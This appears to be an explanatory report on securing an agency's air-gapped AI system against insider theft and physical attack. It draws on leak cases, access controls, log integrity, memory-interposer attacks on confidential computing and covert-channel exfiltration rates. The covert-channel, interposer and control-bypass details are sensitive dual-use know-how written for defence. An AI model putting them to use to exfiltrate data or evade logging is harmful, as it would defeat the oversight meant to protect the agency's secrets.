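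Teixeira maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. According to the Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the access he was given to maintain a top-secret network also let him read the intelligence on it. From about February 2022 he posted rewritten paragraphs of this intelligence on Discord, a chat service. He reportedly worried that colleagues would catch him transcribing, so he began taking documents home, and around January 2023 he started posting photographs of them. He pleaded guilty in 2024.

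Blocking USB ports would not have stopped Teixeira. Staff could be alone for hours on night shifts, and nobody monitored what they printed. Inspectors concluded that IT specialists need access to a system to maintain it, but not to the intelligence on it.

Colleagues also missed chances to stop him. They noticed suspicious behaviour four times, and once saw him writing on a sticky note while he viewed intelligence reports. They told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what it said or whether he destroyed it. Supervisors wrote memos and ordered him to stop. Three people who knew of the incidents deliberately withheld the full details from security officials. The inspectors estimated that a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, according to Nextgov's *USAF cracks down on ‘need to know’ violations* (2023).

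Williams' case most resembles the example agency's situation because he stole from an air-gapped network. He was a manager at Trenchant, a company owned by the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) uses a court document to describe his method. Williams downloaded code from the secure network in Washington and Sydney to a portable hard drive and moved it to a personal computer. There he removed details that pointed to him or the company, then sent the code to a Russian broker. Local 10's *Senior executive for Florida-based defense contractor sentenced in espionage case* (2026) also reports that he used an external drive.

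Williams stole eight components over three years and admitted that this cost the company $35 million. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* reports that he had access to all of Trenchant's products. No control stopped him from copying the components to a drive and leaving with it.

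Trenchant's investigation also lacked independence. When the company learned in October 2024 that some of its code had leaked, Williams oversaw the investigator. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had connected an air-gapped device to the internet. Williams sold more code in June 2025, while the FBI was investigating. In July he told the FBI that the most likely way to steal the code was for someone with access to copy it to a phone or an external drive, and he later admitted that he had used a drive.

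These cases show that one trusted person can take a great deal, and Manning and Williams did so without being system administrators. The cases cannot show how common insider theft is, because nobody knows how many thieves have escaped notice.

### Separating the roles

The first step is to list every account that can do anything in the table above, including those of suppliers, programs and AI agents. When the NSA tried to limit privileged access after Snowden's theft, it could not produce reliable figures. It no longer had the spreadsheet in which it had counted privileged users, and its list of people authorised to transfer data had become corrupted. It made some users reapply for their rights, but auditors found that the number of privileged users then kept rising.

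The agency can then divide the work among people who cannot do one another's jobs:

| Role | Who | Allowed | Not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the system | Three administrators | Repair servers and install approved files | Approve imports, read users' questions or change stored logs |
| Importing | Two transfer agents | Carry and scan files | Approve or install them |
| Approving | Two people outside the administrators' team | Check and sign deliveries | Log in as an administrator |
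| Auditing | The independent reviewer of users' questions | Read the logs | Change the system |

The NSA also divided its administrators into three levels by task, which the auditors considered effective. The agency could let one administrator manage users' computers without giving that person rights on the AI server. Administrators should also have a separate ordinary account for their own questions, so the system treats them like any other user when they search documents.

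This separation fails if people share passwords or if a manager can order staff to skip a check. The auditor should therefore report to someone outside the managers' chain of command. That person also needs the authority to choose an investigator when a manager comes under suspicion. This arrangement would have kept Williams away from the inquiry at Trenchant.

### The two-person rule

Some tasks would still give one person too much power. Under the two-person rule, two authorised people have to approve or carry out an action together. The agency should apply it to copying weights, documents or logs, changing the model or its instructions, changing permissions, creating accounts and turning off logging.

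With administrators A, B and C, the rule leaves no one able to act alone. But A and B can collude, as can A and C, or B and C, so three pairs can still bypass it. To see how much the rule helps, suppose each administrator has a 1 percent chance of being willing to steal in a given year, independently of the others. Without the rule, the chance that at least one could steal is

1 − 0.99³ = 0.0297, or about 3 percent.

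With the rule, at least two have to be dishonest, and the chance falls to

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent.

The rule makes theft about 100 times less likely in this example, but the result depends on the administrators acting independently. Friends may trust each other too much to check, and a junior employee may not dare to refuse a senior one. A dishonest administrator can also deceive an honest colleague, for example by describing a copy of the corpus as a routine backup. For the most sensitive tasks, the second person should come from outside the administrators' team.

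The rule has technical weaknesses too. If A knows B's password, A can supply both approvals. A could also create an account for an employee who does not exist, so creating accounts needs two people. An administrator with full control of a server can change the program that enforces the rule on it, so the approval program should run on a separate machine that the administrators cannot change.

After Snowden's disclosures, the NSA began requiring two people in its data centres. Three years later, auditors judged that the agency had only partly implemented this rule, and they saw unlocked server racks at three sites. The second person has to watch what the first one does, not just enter the room with them.

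### Granting access for one task

Administrators do not need their full rights all day. To install a fix, an administrator can submit a request that names the machine, the task and a time limit. Another person approves it, and the system grants the extra rights until the time runs out. If an administrator needs these rights for four hours a week, a stolen password gives full access for about 2 percent of the week (4 ÷ 168 hours) instead of all of it.

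Administrators should not have permission to read documents for ordinary maintenance. They can test the search software with invented documents and ask a permitted user to confirm that it works with real ones. This addresses the failure in Teixeira's case.

Access can outlast its time limit if an administrator leaves behind a new account or a program scheduled to run later. After each task, the system should compare its accounts and scheduled programs with a list made before the task and report any difference to the auditor. The time limit also gives little protection if the approver accepts requests out of habit, such as a request for eight hours to restart a server.

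### Sending logs to a separate machine

An administrator who can erase the logs can hide most misuse. The agency can prevent this by sending each log entry, as soon as the server creates it, through a data diode to a machine where the administrators have no accounts. An administrator can still delete the entry on the AI server, but not the copy. Both machines are on the isolated side, so the diode does not weaken the air gap.

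The log machine can also store the hash of each entry in the next one. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate all the later hashes. The auditor keeps a daily paper record of the latest hash, so a rewritten log will not match that record.

Someone could still stop the server from sending entries, so the server should send a signal every minute, and the log machine should raise an alarm if the signals stop. An administrator with full control might keep the signals going while sending false entries. The auditor should therefore compare the log with records from other equipment, such as door locks, printers and storage.

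Logs help only if someone reads them. If administrators make 30 privileged changes a day and the auditor needs two minutes to match each one to an approved request, checking them adds an hour to the 3 hours and 20 minutes already needed for flagged questions. Automatic alerts can find sudden bulk copying. An ordinary user who asks 20 questions a day and receives three passages for each sees 60 passages, so an account that retrieves 3,000 in a day should prompt a call to its user. But a thief who stays at 60 passages a day can collect 15,000 in 250 working days without triggering this alert.

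### Checking permissions at retrieval

Staff should import each document with its list of permitted readers and attach that list to every passage from the document in the index. When a user asks a question, the search software first excludes passages the user isn't permitted to read, then picks the closest matches from the rest. The model receives only those matches. Instructing the model not to reveal secret text is a much weaker protection, because a prompt injection or an unusual question may get around the instruction.

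The order of these steps matters. If the software picked the three closest passages first and then removed forbidden ones, the engineer who is allowed to read one document in ten would often receive nothing. If the passages were spread evenly across the documents, the chance that the check would remove all three would be 0.9³, or 73 percent. Users might then press administrators to turn off the check.

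Wilcom recommends one index with strong filters rather than separate collections of documents, which can lose useful context or become harder to manage. But one mistake in the filter can expose everything in the index. The agency could keep its few most sensitive projects in a separate index and use filters for the rest.

If the index receives new permission lists only with the quarterly delivery, someone who leaves a project could keep access to its documents for up to 90 days. The software should check a current list on the isolated side each time a user asks a question. It must also check permissions before it reuses a stored answer, because an answer written for one user may contain facts that another is not allowed to see.

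A filter cannot protect documents that the agency used to train an adapter, so the agency should let people use the adapter only if they are allowed to read all of those documents.

### Keeping keys in hardware

An administrator can bypass the search filter by reading the corpus files from the disk. Encryption prevents this only if the administrator cannot also read the key. The agency can encrypt the weights, corpus and logs using a hardware security module, a device that stores keys and uses them without letting anyone copy them out. The agency can then set the module to unlock the data only after two people have inserted their smart cards.

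The agency's signing key should be in the module too, and the two approvers should hold the cards for signing. An administrator acting alone could then neither approve an import nor register a different model.

This protection is weaker while the system is running, because the server has to keep the decrypted weights and retrieved text in memory, where someone with full control of the server can copy them. So two people should be present for any task that needs full control. The agency also needs spare cards in a sealed safe, because losing too many cards could lock it out of its own documents.

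### Objections to these controls

Small organisations can reasonably object that they lack the staff to require two administrators for a task. If each of the three administrators works on 80 percent of days, independently of the others, at least one is present on 99 percent of days but at least two on only about 90 percent. A task that needs two would have to wait on about 26 of 250 working days. Training a fourth person to act as the second administrator would reduce this to about seven days, but would raise the number of pairs who could collude from three to six. That person can have another job but must understand the commands well enough to notice a wrong one. The agency can help by writing out common tasks in advance and letting one administrator do routine restarts alone.

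In an emergency, waiting for a second person can do more harm than letting one act. One person should always be able to shut the system down, because this requires no access to secrets. Restarting it can require two people. If an AI assistant fails at night, the agency can usually wait until morning, but for faults that need fixing immediately, it can keep an emergency password in a sealed envelope in a safe. Opening the safe should alert the auditor, who reviews everything the administrator did, and staff should then change the password.

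Administrators may feel that these rules treat them as suspects, so the rules should apply to everyone with the same access, including managers. Vetting cannot replace the rules: Manning and Teixeira both had security clearances, and Williams had worked for an Australian intelligence agency. Reliable logs also protect innocent people. According to Zetter Zero Day, Trenchant dismissed another employee whom it reportedly suspected of stealing code, and he denies it. An independent record of who copied which files could help settle such a dispute.

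Harsh enforcement can still discourage reporting. Some of Teixeira's colleagues withheld details because they feared that security officials would "overreact". Staff are more likely to report a worrying incident if the first response is a conversation and a temporary limit on access rather than immediate dismissal.

The log machine also needs an administrator, who could misuse it. No arrangement removes this risk entirely, but the agency can deny that administrator an account on the AI server. A thief on the AI server would then need the administrator's help to erase the evidence. The agency should encrypt the contents of the log entries with a key that only the auditor can use, so that the log machine's administrator cannot read users' questions. A second reviewer can check the auditor's use of the logs once a month.

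The NSA told the auditors that it could not eliminate all risk from insiders. The auditors agreed but said it could have done more to reduce that risk. Of the seven measures they examined, two were effective, two partly in place and three not effective. NSA officials said the urgency after Snowden's disclosures had led them to act before they had a full plan. The example agency can avoid that pressure by setting up these controls before it loads any secret documents.

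## Protecting the hardware and its surroundings

Passwords and approvals restrict people who use the system through its software. Someone who can touch the server, such as a burglar, a cleaner or a visiting repair technician, can get around many of these controls. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists physical threats to AI systems that range from planting a portable device to an armed break-in and a military takeover. The example agency can stop someone who needs only a few minutes alone with the server, though not an army.

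| Action | What the person gains | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a disk or the whole server | Every file on it, if the disk is not encrypted | Locked room, disk encryption |
| Start the server from a USB drive | Files that the normal operating system would refuse to open | Disk encryption, secure start-up |
| Use a management or debug port | Control of the machine below the operating system | Locked rack, disabled ports |
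| Attach a device | A recording of keystrokes or network traffic | Inspections, tamper seals |
| Change a part before delivery or during a repair | Lasting access to whatever the part handles | Careful buying, escorts, inspections |

Many servers let staff replace a disk from the front without switching the machine off, so a thief can take one in under a minute. An attacker can also start the server from a USB drive and copy its files, which takes longer but may leave nothing missing. File permissions don't prevent either attack, because an operating system other than the agency's own can ignore them.

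### Disk encryption and secure start-up

Disk encryption scrambles everything on a disk with a key. A stolen disk is useless without the key, so the agency has to decide where to keep the key. Many servers store it in a security chip on the main board, which releases it automatically at start-up. This protects a single stolen disk, but a thief who takes the whole server also takes the chip. Keeping the key in the agency's hardware security module avoids this problem if the module is in a different locked room from the server.

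Someone who can open a running server may also be able to recover the disk encryption key from its memory. In 2008, Alex Halderman and colleagues showed that ordinary memory chips keep their contents for seconds or longer after losing power, and they recovered disk encryption keys from such chips.

Secure start-up prevents someone from replacing the software that requests the key. The server's firmware checks the signature on the first program it loads, that program checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. The security chip can also record a hash of each program and release the disk key only if they all match the expected values. A legitimate firmware update also changes a hash, so the agency needs to keep a recovery key in a sealed safe.

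These checks cover only the software that loads at start-up. They do not detect a keystroke recorder between the keyboard and the computer, and they may accept an old signed program with a known flaw unless staff have revoked it.

### Confidential computing and the attacks of 2025

Confidential computing is meant to protect data while a server uses it. The processor encrypts a program's memory and prevents the operating system from reading it. The processor also signs a report, called an attestation, that shows which software is running in the protected memory. A customer can check the attestation before sending secrets to a computer in someone else's building.

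In 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on this protection. Both use an interposer, a device that fits between a memory module and its slot. The parts for the Battering RAM device cost about $50, and the TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the attacks work because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. In TEE.fail, the interposer records encrypted data on its way to memory, and the researchers work out secrets from repeated patterns. In Battering RAM, the interposer makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory, which lets an attacker reach data that the processor should keep separate.

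SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM and a related attack, WireTap, worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on DDR5, which newer servers use. TEE.fail also defeated attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, because it depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. An attacker could therefore make an unprotected machine appear protected.

AMD and Intel do not treat these attacks as flaws they have to fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because the product is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position and lists the affected processors, including fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.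 The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

*TEE Anchor* concludes that, as of 2026, waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic. Intel once sold consumer processors that encrypted repeated data differently each time, but it discontinued that technology partly because it was slow.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs no interposer and uses only software to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD introduced Milan in 2021, and the attack may not work on newer generations. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that Nvidia's confidential computing encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the graphics processor, but leaves the weights unencrypted in the graphics processor's own memory. Access rules stop unauthorised software from reading them there. Encrypting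 that memory would slow every calculation too much.

Confidential computing is most valuable to customers who do not control the building. The agency controls its server room, so it can prevent interposer attacks by locking the room. An attacker would also have to open the server to fit an interposer, and the server normally has to be off for that. The server sends a signal to the separate log machine every minute, so a ten-minute shutdown would leave ten signals missing. Staff should inspect the inside of a server after any unexplained shutdown.

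If its hardware supports confidential computing, the agency can still turn it on to make theft harder for malware or for an administrator who cannot open the server. The agency should not buy new processors mainly for this feature.

### Tampering before delivery and during repairs

Locks do not help if someone altered the server before it arrived. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet devices inside 16 electric typewriters used by American diplomats in the Soviet Union that recorded what people typed and sent it out by radio. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an NSA document describing how the agency's staff intercepted network equipment in transit and fitted it with implants. State intelligence services chose specific targets in both cases, so they are weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary buyer.

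The agency can make itself harder to target by buying standard models through a regular supplier without saying what they are for. When a server arrives, staff should compare the serial numbers with the maker's list, check the seals, open the case and compare the inside with photographs of an identical machine. They should then reinstall the firmware from the maker's signed files. These steps can reveal an added circuit board or altered firmware, but not a change inside a chip. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) warns that a malicious component within a processor package can bypass a security component in the same package.

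X-rays and electrical tests can find more, but they require specialists and a trustworthy sample for comparison. These methods make sense for an agency that expects a foreign intelligence service to intercept its deliveries. Other agencies would benefit more from inspecting every machine by eye than from X-raying one.

Repairs give an outsider access to the hardware and an excuse to open the case. An employee who understands the work should stay with the technician throughout, because an escort who cannot tell a memory module from an interposer will notice theft but not tampering. The technician should use the agency's tools and laptop. Staff should photograph the inside of the case before and after the repair, put on new seals, and keep every part the technician removes.

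### Disposing of drives and accelerators

A failed drive that the server can no longer read may still hold thousands of documents that a laboratory can recover. The September 2025 revision of the US guide, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced a 2014 edition and put more weight on having one disposal programme for the whole organisation. For most technical steps, NIST (2025) now refers readers to other standards, such as IEEE 2883.

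Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guide's three methods. Clearing overwrites the storage that users can reach, which stops casual recovery. Purging uses stronger techniques that should prevent recovery even in a laboratory. Destroying means shredding or burning the device. Overwriting is unreliable on solid-state drives because they keep spare storage areas that ordinary programs cannot reach.

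Cryptographic erasure is a form of purging in which staff destroy the encryption key instead of the data. It takes seconds, but it works only if the drive encrypted everything from the first day and no copy of the key survives. Staff therefore also have to destroy the recovery key in the safe.

A failed drive may not carry out an erase command. The agency should therefore encrypt every drive when it is new and physically destroy it when it leaves service. If the system has 24 drives and 2 percent fail each year, staff will destroy about one failed drive every two years. Manufacturers often want failed drives back under warranty, so the agency should buy a contract that lets it keep them. Two people should check the serial number when a drive is destroyed, because otherwise a missing drive looks the same as a shredded one in the records.

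Deciding whether to return or destroy a failed accelerator is harder than for a drive, because accelerators cost far more and retain less data. Their main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but the board also has small permanent memory chips for firmware and settings. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* notes that laboratory equipment can read memory directly from a chip. The agency should ask the maker in writing what each permanent chip stores. If the chips store only firmware and settings, returning the accelerator may be acceptable. If the maker will not answer, an agency with highly secret data should destroy the accelerator. Staff should inspect a repaired accelerator as carefully as a new one.

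Printers, network switches and management controllers also store documents or passwords, so they belong on the disposal list too.

### Covert channels

To use a covert channel, such as light, sound, heat or radio emission from the hardware, an attacker has to get malware onto the isolated computer and a receiver close to it. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026) explains that a side channel does not require infecting the computer. The receiver picks up signals that the computer gives off in normal use.

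*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) demonstrated a new covert channel that uses the power supply to USB devices. Malware with administrator rights switches a device between two states to represent ones and zeros. In one test, an app on a phone charging from the computer read the signal at 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second. In another, a person or camera could watch a USB mouse go on and off at 1 bit per second. A radio receiver also detected the signal, but its antenna was touching the cable. The switching can cause notifications and visible flickering, so the attacker may have to wait until nobody is at the desk.

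Choi and colleagues also compared the rates that earlier researchers had measured. The last two columns below show how long each channel would need at its highest rate.

| Channel | Highest reported rate | Receiver | 256-bit key | Page of 3,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor heat | 8 bits per hour | Temperature sensor in a nearby computer | 32 hours | 125 days |
| USB power | 1 bit per second | Person or camera | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 6 hours 40 minutes |
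| Processor's magnetic field | 5 bits per second | Phone | 51 seconds | 80 minutes |
| Speaker inside the computer | 20 bits per second | Microphone | 13 seconds | 20 minutes |
| Connected speakers | 166 bits per second | Other speakers or headphones | 1.5 seconds | 2 minutes 25 seconds |
| Radio from a USB connection | 640 bits per second | Radio receiver | 0.4 seconds | 38 seconds |
| Current in the power line | 1,000 bits per second | Sensor on the power line | 0.26 seconds | 24 seconds |

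Light can carry data out faster. In 2017 Mordechai Guri and colleagues sent up to 4,000 bits per second by blinking a computer's disk-activity light, but the receiver needed a direct line of sight to it.

Removing one component does not eliminate a whole category of covert channels. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) describes malware that makes a screen emit sound, so a computer without speakers can still leak data through sound. *RAMBO* (2024) describes malware that sends radio signals from a computer's memory, a component every computer needs. The receiver can be as small as the smartwatch used in *SmartAttack* (2025).

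Some channels carry data inward. Staat, Davidovich and Paar (2025), in *Talking to the Airgap*, ran their own software on small devices that had no radio and found that the wiring on the circuit boards could pick up radio signals. All 14 devices they tested responded, including cryptocurrency wallets and a drone, but they did not test AI servers. One device received 1,000 bits per second without errors at 20 metres, and it did not need a line of sight to the transmitter. At that rate, an attacker could send a new 1,000-byte command to malware already on the device in 8 seconds.

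Staat and colleagues also list the ranges of earlier channels for sending data into an isolated system: 0.4 metres for heat, 8 metres for ultrasound, 25 metres for a laser and 130 metres for infrared light aimed at a camera. All the channels they list needed a clear path, except some radio channels.

These are all laboratory results. Choi and colleagues name no real theft that used a covert channel, and the real attacks that Staat and colleagues mention entered through portable media or tampered supplies. There seems to be no public record of a real theft that used this kind of channel. That is only weak evidence that none has happened, because an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a success secret. The bugged typewriters show that states use hidden radio transmitters, but those were added parts that an inspection could find.

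### How long a leak would take

At 1,000 bits per second, the highest rate in the comparison by Choi and colleagues, a covert channel sends a 256-bit key in

256 ÷ 1,000 = 0.256 seconds.

The same division gives the earlier figures of 24 seconds for a page, at 8 bits per character, and about 35 years for the agency's 140 GB model. A portable disk that writes 1 GB per second can copy the model in 140 seconds.

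| Data | Covert channel at 1,000 bits per second | Portable disk at 1 GB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 0.26 seconds | Almost instantly |
| Page of text | 24 seconds | Almost instantly |
| 200 MB adapter | 18.5 days | 0.2 seconds |
| 5 GB of document text | 463 days | 5 seconds |
| 35 GB compressed model | 9 years | 35 seconds |
| 140 GB model | 35 years | 140 seconds |

The covert-channel times assume that the malware transmits continuously without errors and that the receiver stays in place. Even so, 18.5 days to transmit the adapter is short enough to worry about if the agency trained it on secret reports.

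The disk is 8 million times faster, so the agency should spend its money first on preventing people from connecting disks or carrying them out. This applies most strongly to large files, because even a slow channel is fast enough to steal a key or a password. A thief who already has an encrypted disk needs only the key, which is another reason to keep keys in the hardware security module.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) similarly concludes that, for monitored AI clusters, trying to block every bit is probably futile and the remaining risk is not bulk theft.

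### Which controls are worth their price

| Control | What it mainly prevents | When it is worth the price |
|---|---|---|
| Locked room with an entry log | Theft of disks, tampering, starting from other media | Always |
| Escorts for visitors | Tampering during repairs and cleaning | Always |
| Encrypting and destroying drives | Recovery of data from lost or discarded drives | Always |
| Tamper seals | Unnoticed opening of a server | Always, if someone checks them |
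| Ban on phones and watches | Photographs, hotspots and nearby receivers | Always in the server room, and wherever people read secret documents |
| Distance from public areas | Reception of light, sound and radio | When choosing or rearranging rooms |
| Shielded room | Reception of radio emissions outside the room | When a foreign intelligence service is a realistic threat |

The entry log should record each person separately. If two people walk in on one card, the log will contain only one name. A camera over the door can catch this, but its view should not include screens or keyboards. It should also not be on the isolated network, where malware could use it to receive infrared signals.

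Seals are cheap but easy to misuse. Staff have to record each seal's number and check it against the record every week, since an attacker can break a seal and replace it with a similar one. A seal does not stop anyone from opening the server, so it is useful only if someone will investigate when the number is wrong.

A phone ban needs lockers outside the door and exceptions for medical devices. It stops staff from charging phones from isolated computers, which removes one of the SPECTER receivers.

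If the agency plans early, it can often put more distance between its hardware and potential eavesdroppers at no extra cost. In open space, doubling the distance to a radio source cuts the received power to a quarter. A server room in the middle of the building is better than one beside the car park or a neighbouring company's office, and a room without windows blocks both cameras and lasers.

Shielding surrounds a room or rack with metal that blocks radio waves. Every door, cable and ventilation duct is a possible gap, so shielding is expensive to retrofit and a technician has to test it regularly. It also doesn't stop every signal, and *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* lists a method that uses magnetic fields to send data through a metal enclosure. The Foundation for American Innovation found that, outside classified sites, data-centre standards rarely recommend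 enough control of emissions, so an agency with strong reasons to buy shielding cannot rely on an ordinary data-centre certificate. An agency that still lets visitors into its server room unescorted should fix that before buying shielding.

### RAND's security levels

RAND (2024), a US research organisation, used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Each level includes the ones below it and is defined by the attackers it should stop. The level 5 measures in the table come from a later draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

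| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main physical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Guards, authorised entry only, visitor log |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Rooms guarded or locked at all times, searches for intruders and unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | More guards, a log of all access, no devices near the weights, basic protection against emissions |
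| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Double-door entry, two people always present, full shielding, tamper-protected accelerators |

The agency's locked room, escorts, device ban and entry log would cover much of the physical security in SL3 and some of that in SL4. The agency could not claim either level with these controls alone, because each level also includes many measures for networks, software and staff. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme.

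SL4 includes confidential computing where it is available. RAND published that advice a year before TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Confidential computing still makes sense against attackers who control only the software, but the agency should not treat it as a substitute for the guards and locks that SL4 also includes.

Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants leading AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft prohibits windows in secure areas except where safety codes require them, and bans all wireless equipment. It also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights, so that copying a model would take too long. This relies on the same arithmetic as the 35-year figure above,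 and the limit doesn't work for small files.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial accelerators do not meet their draft's requirements, and that the makers of these chips exclude physical attacks from what they promise to stop. The draft also leaves open how much shielding the racks need and whether a company that certifies its own building provides meaningful assurance.

Both schemes were written for companies whose weights are their most valuable secret. RAND says that protecting particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Anyone can download the agency's original 140 GB model, so it is not worth stealing. The agency's adapter, documents and logs need the protection instead, and they are much smaller.

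In July 2026 RAND extended its approach to secrets of this kind with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers the techniques and know-how behind AI systems and sets out 44 ways to steal them and five matching security levels. It notes that a thief can get some of these secrets from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. The same is true of many of the agency's documents, so a phone ban and a desk that faces away from the window protect them better than any limit on how fast data can leave the server.
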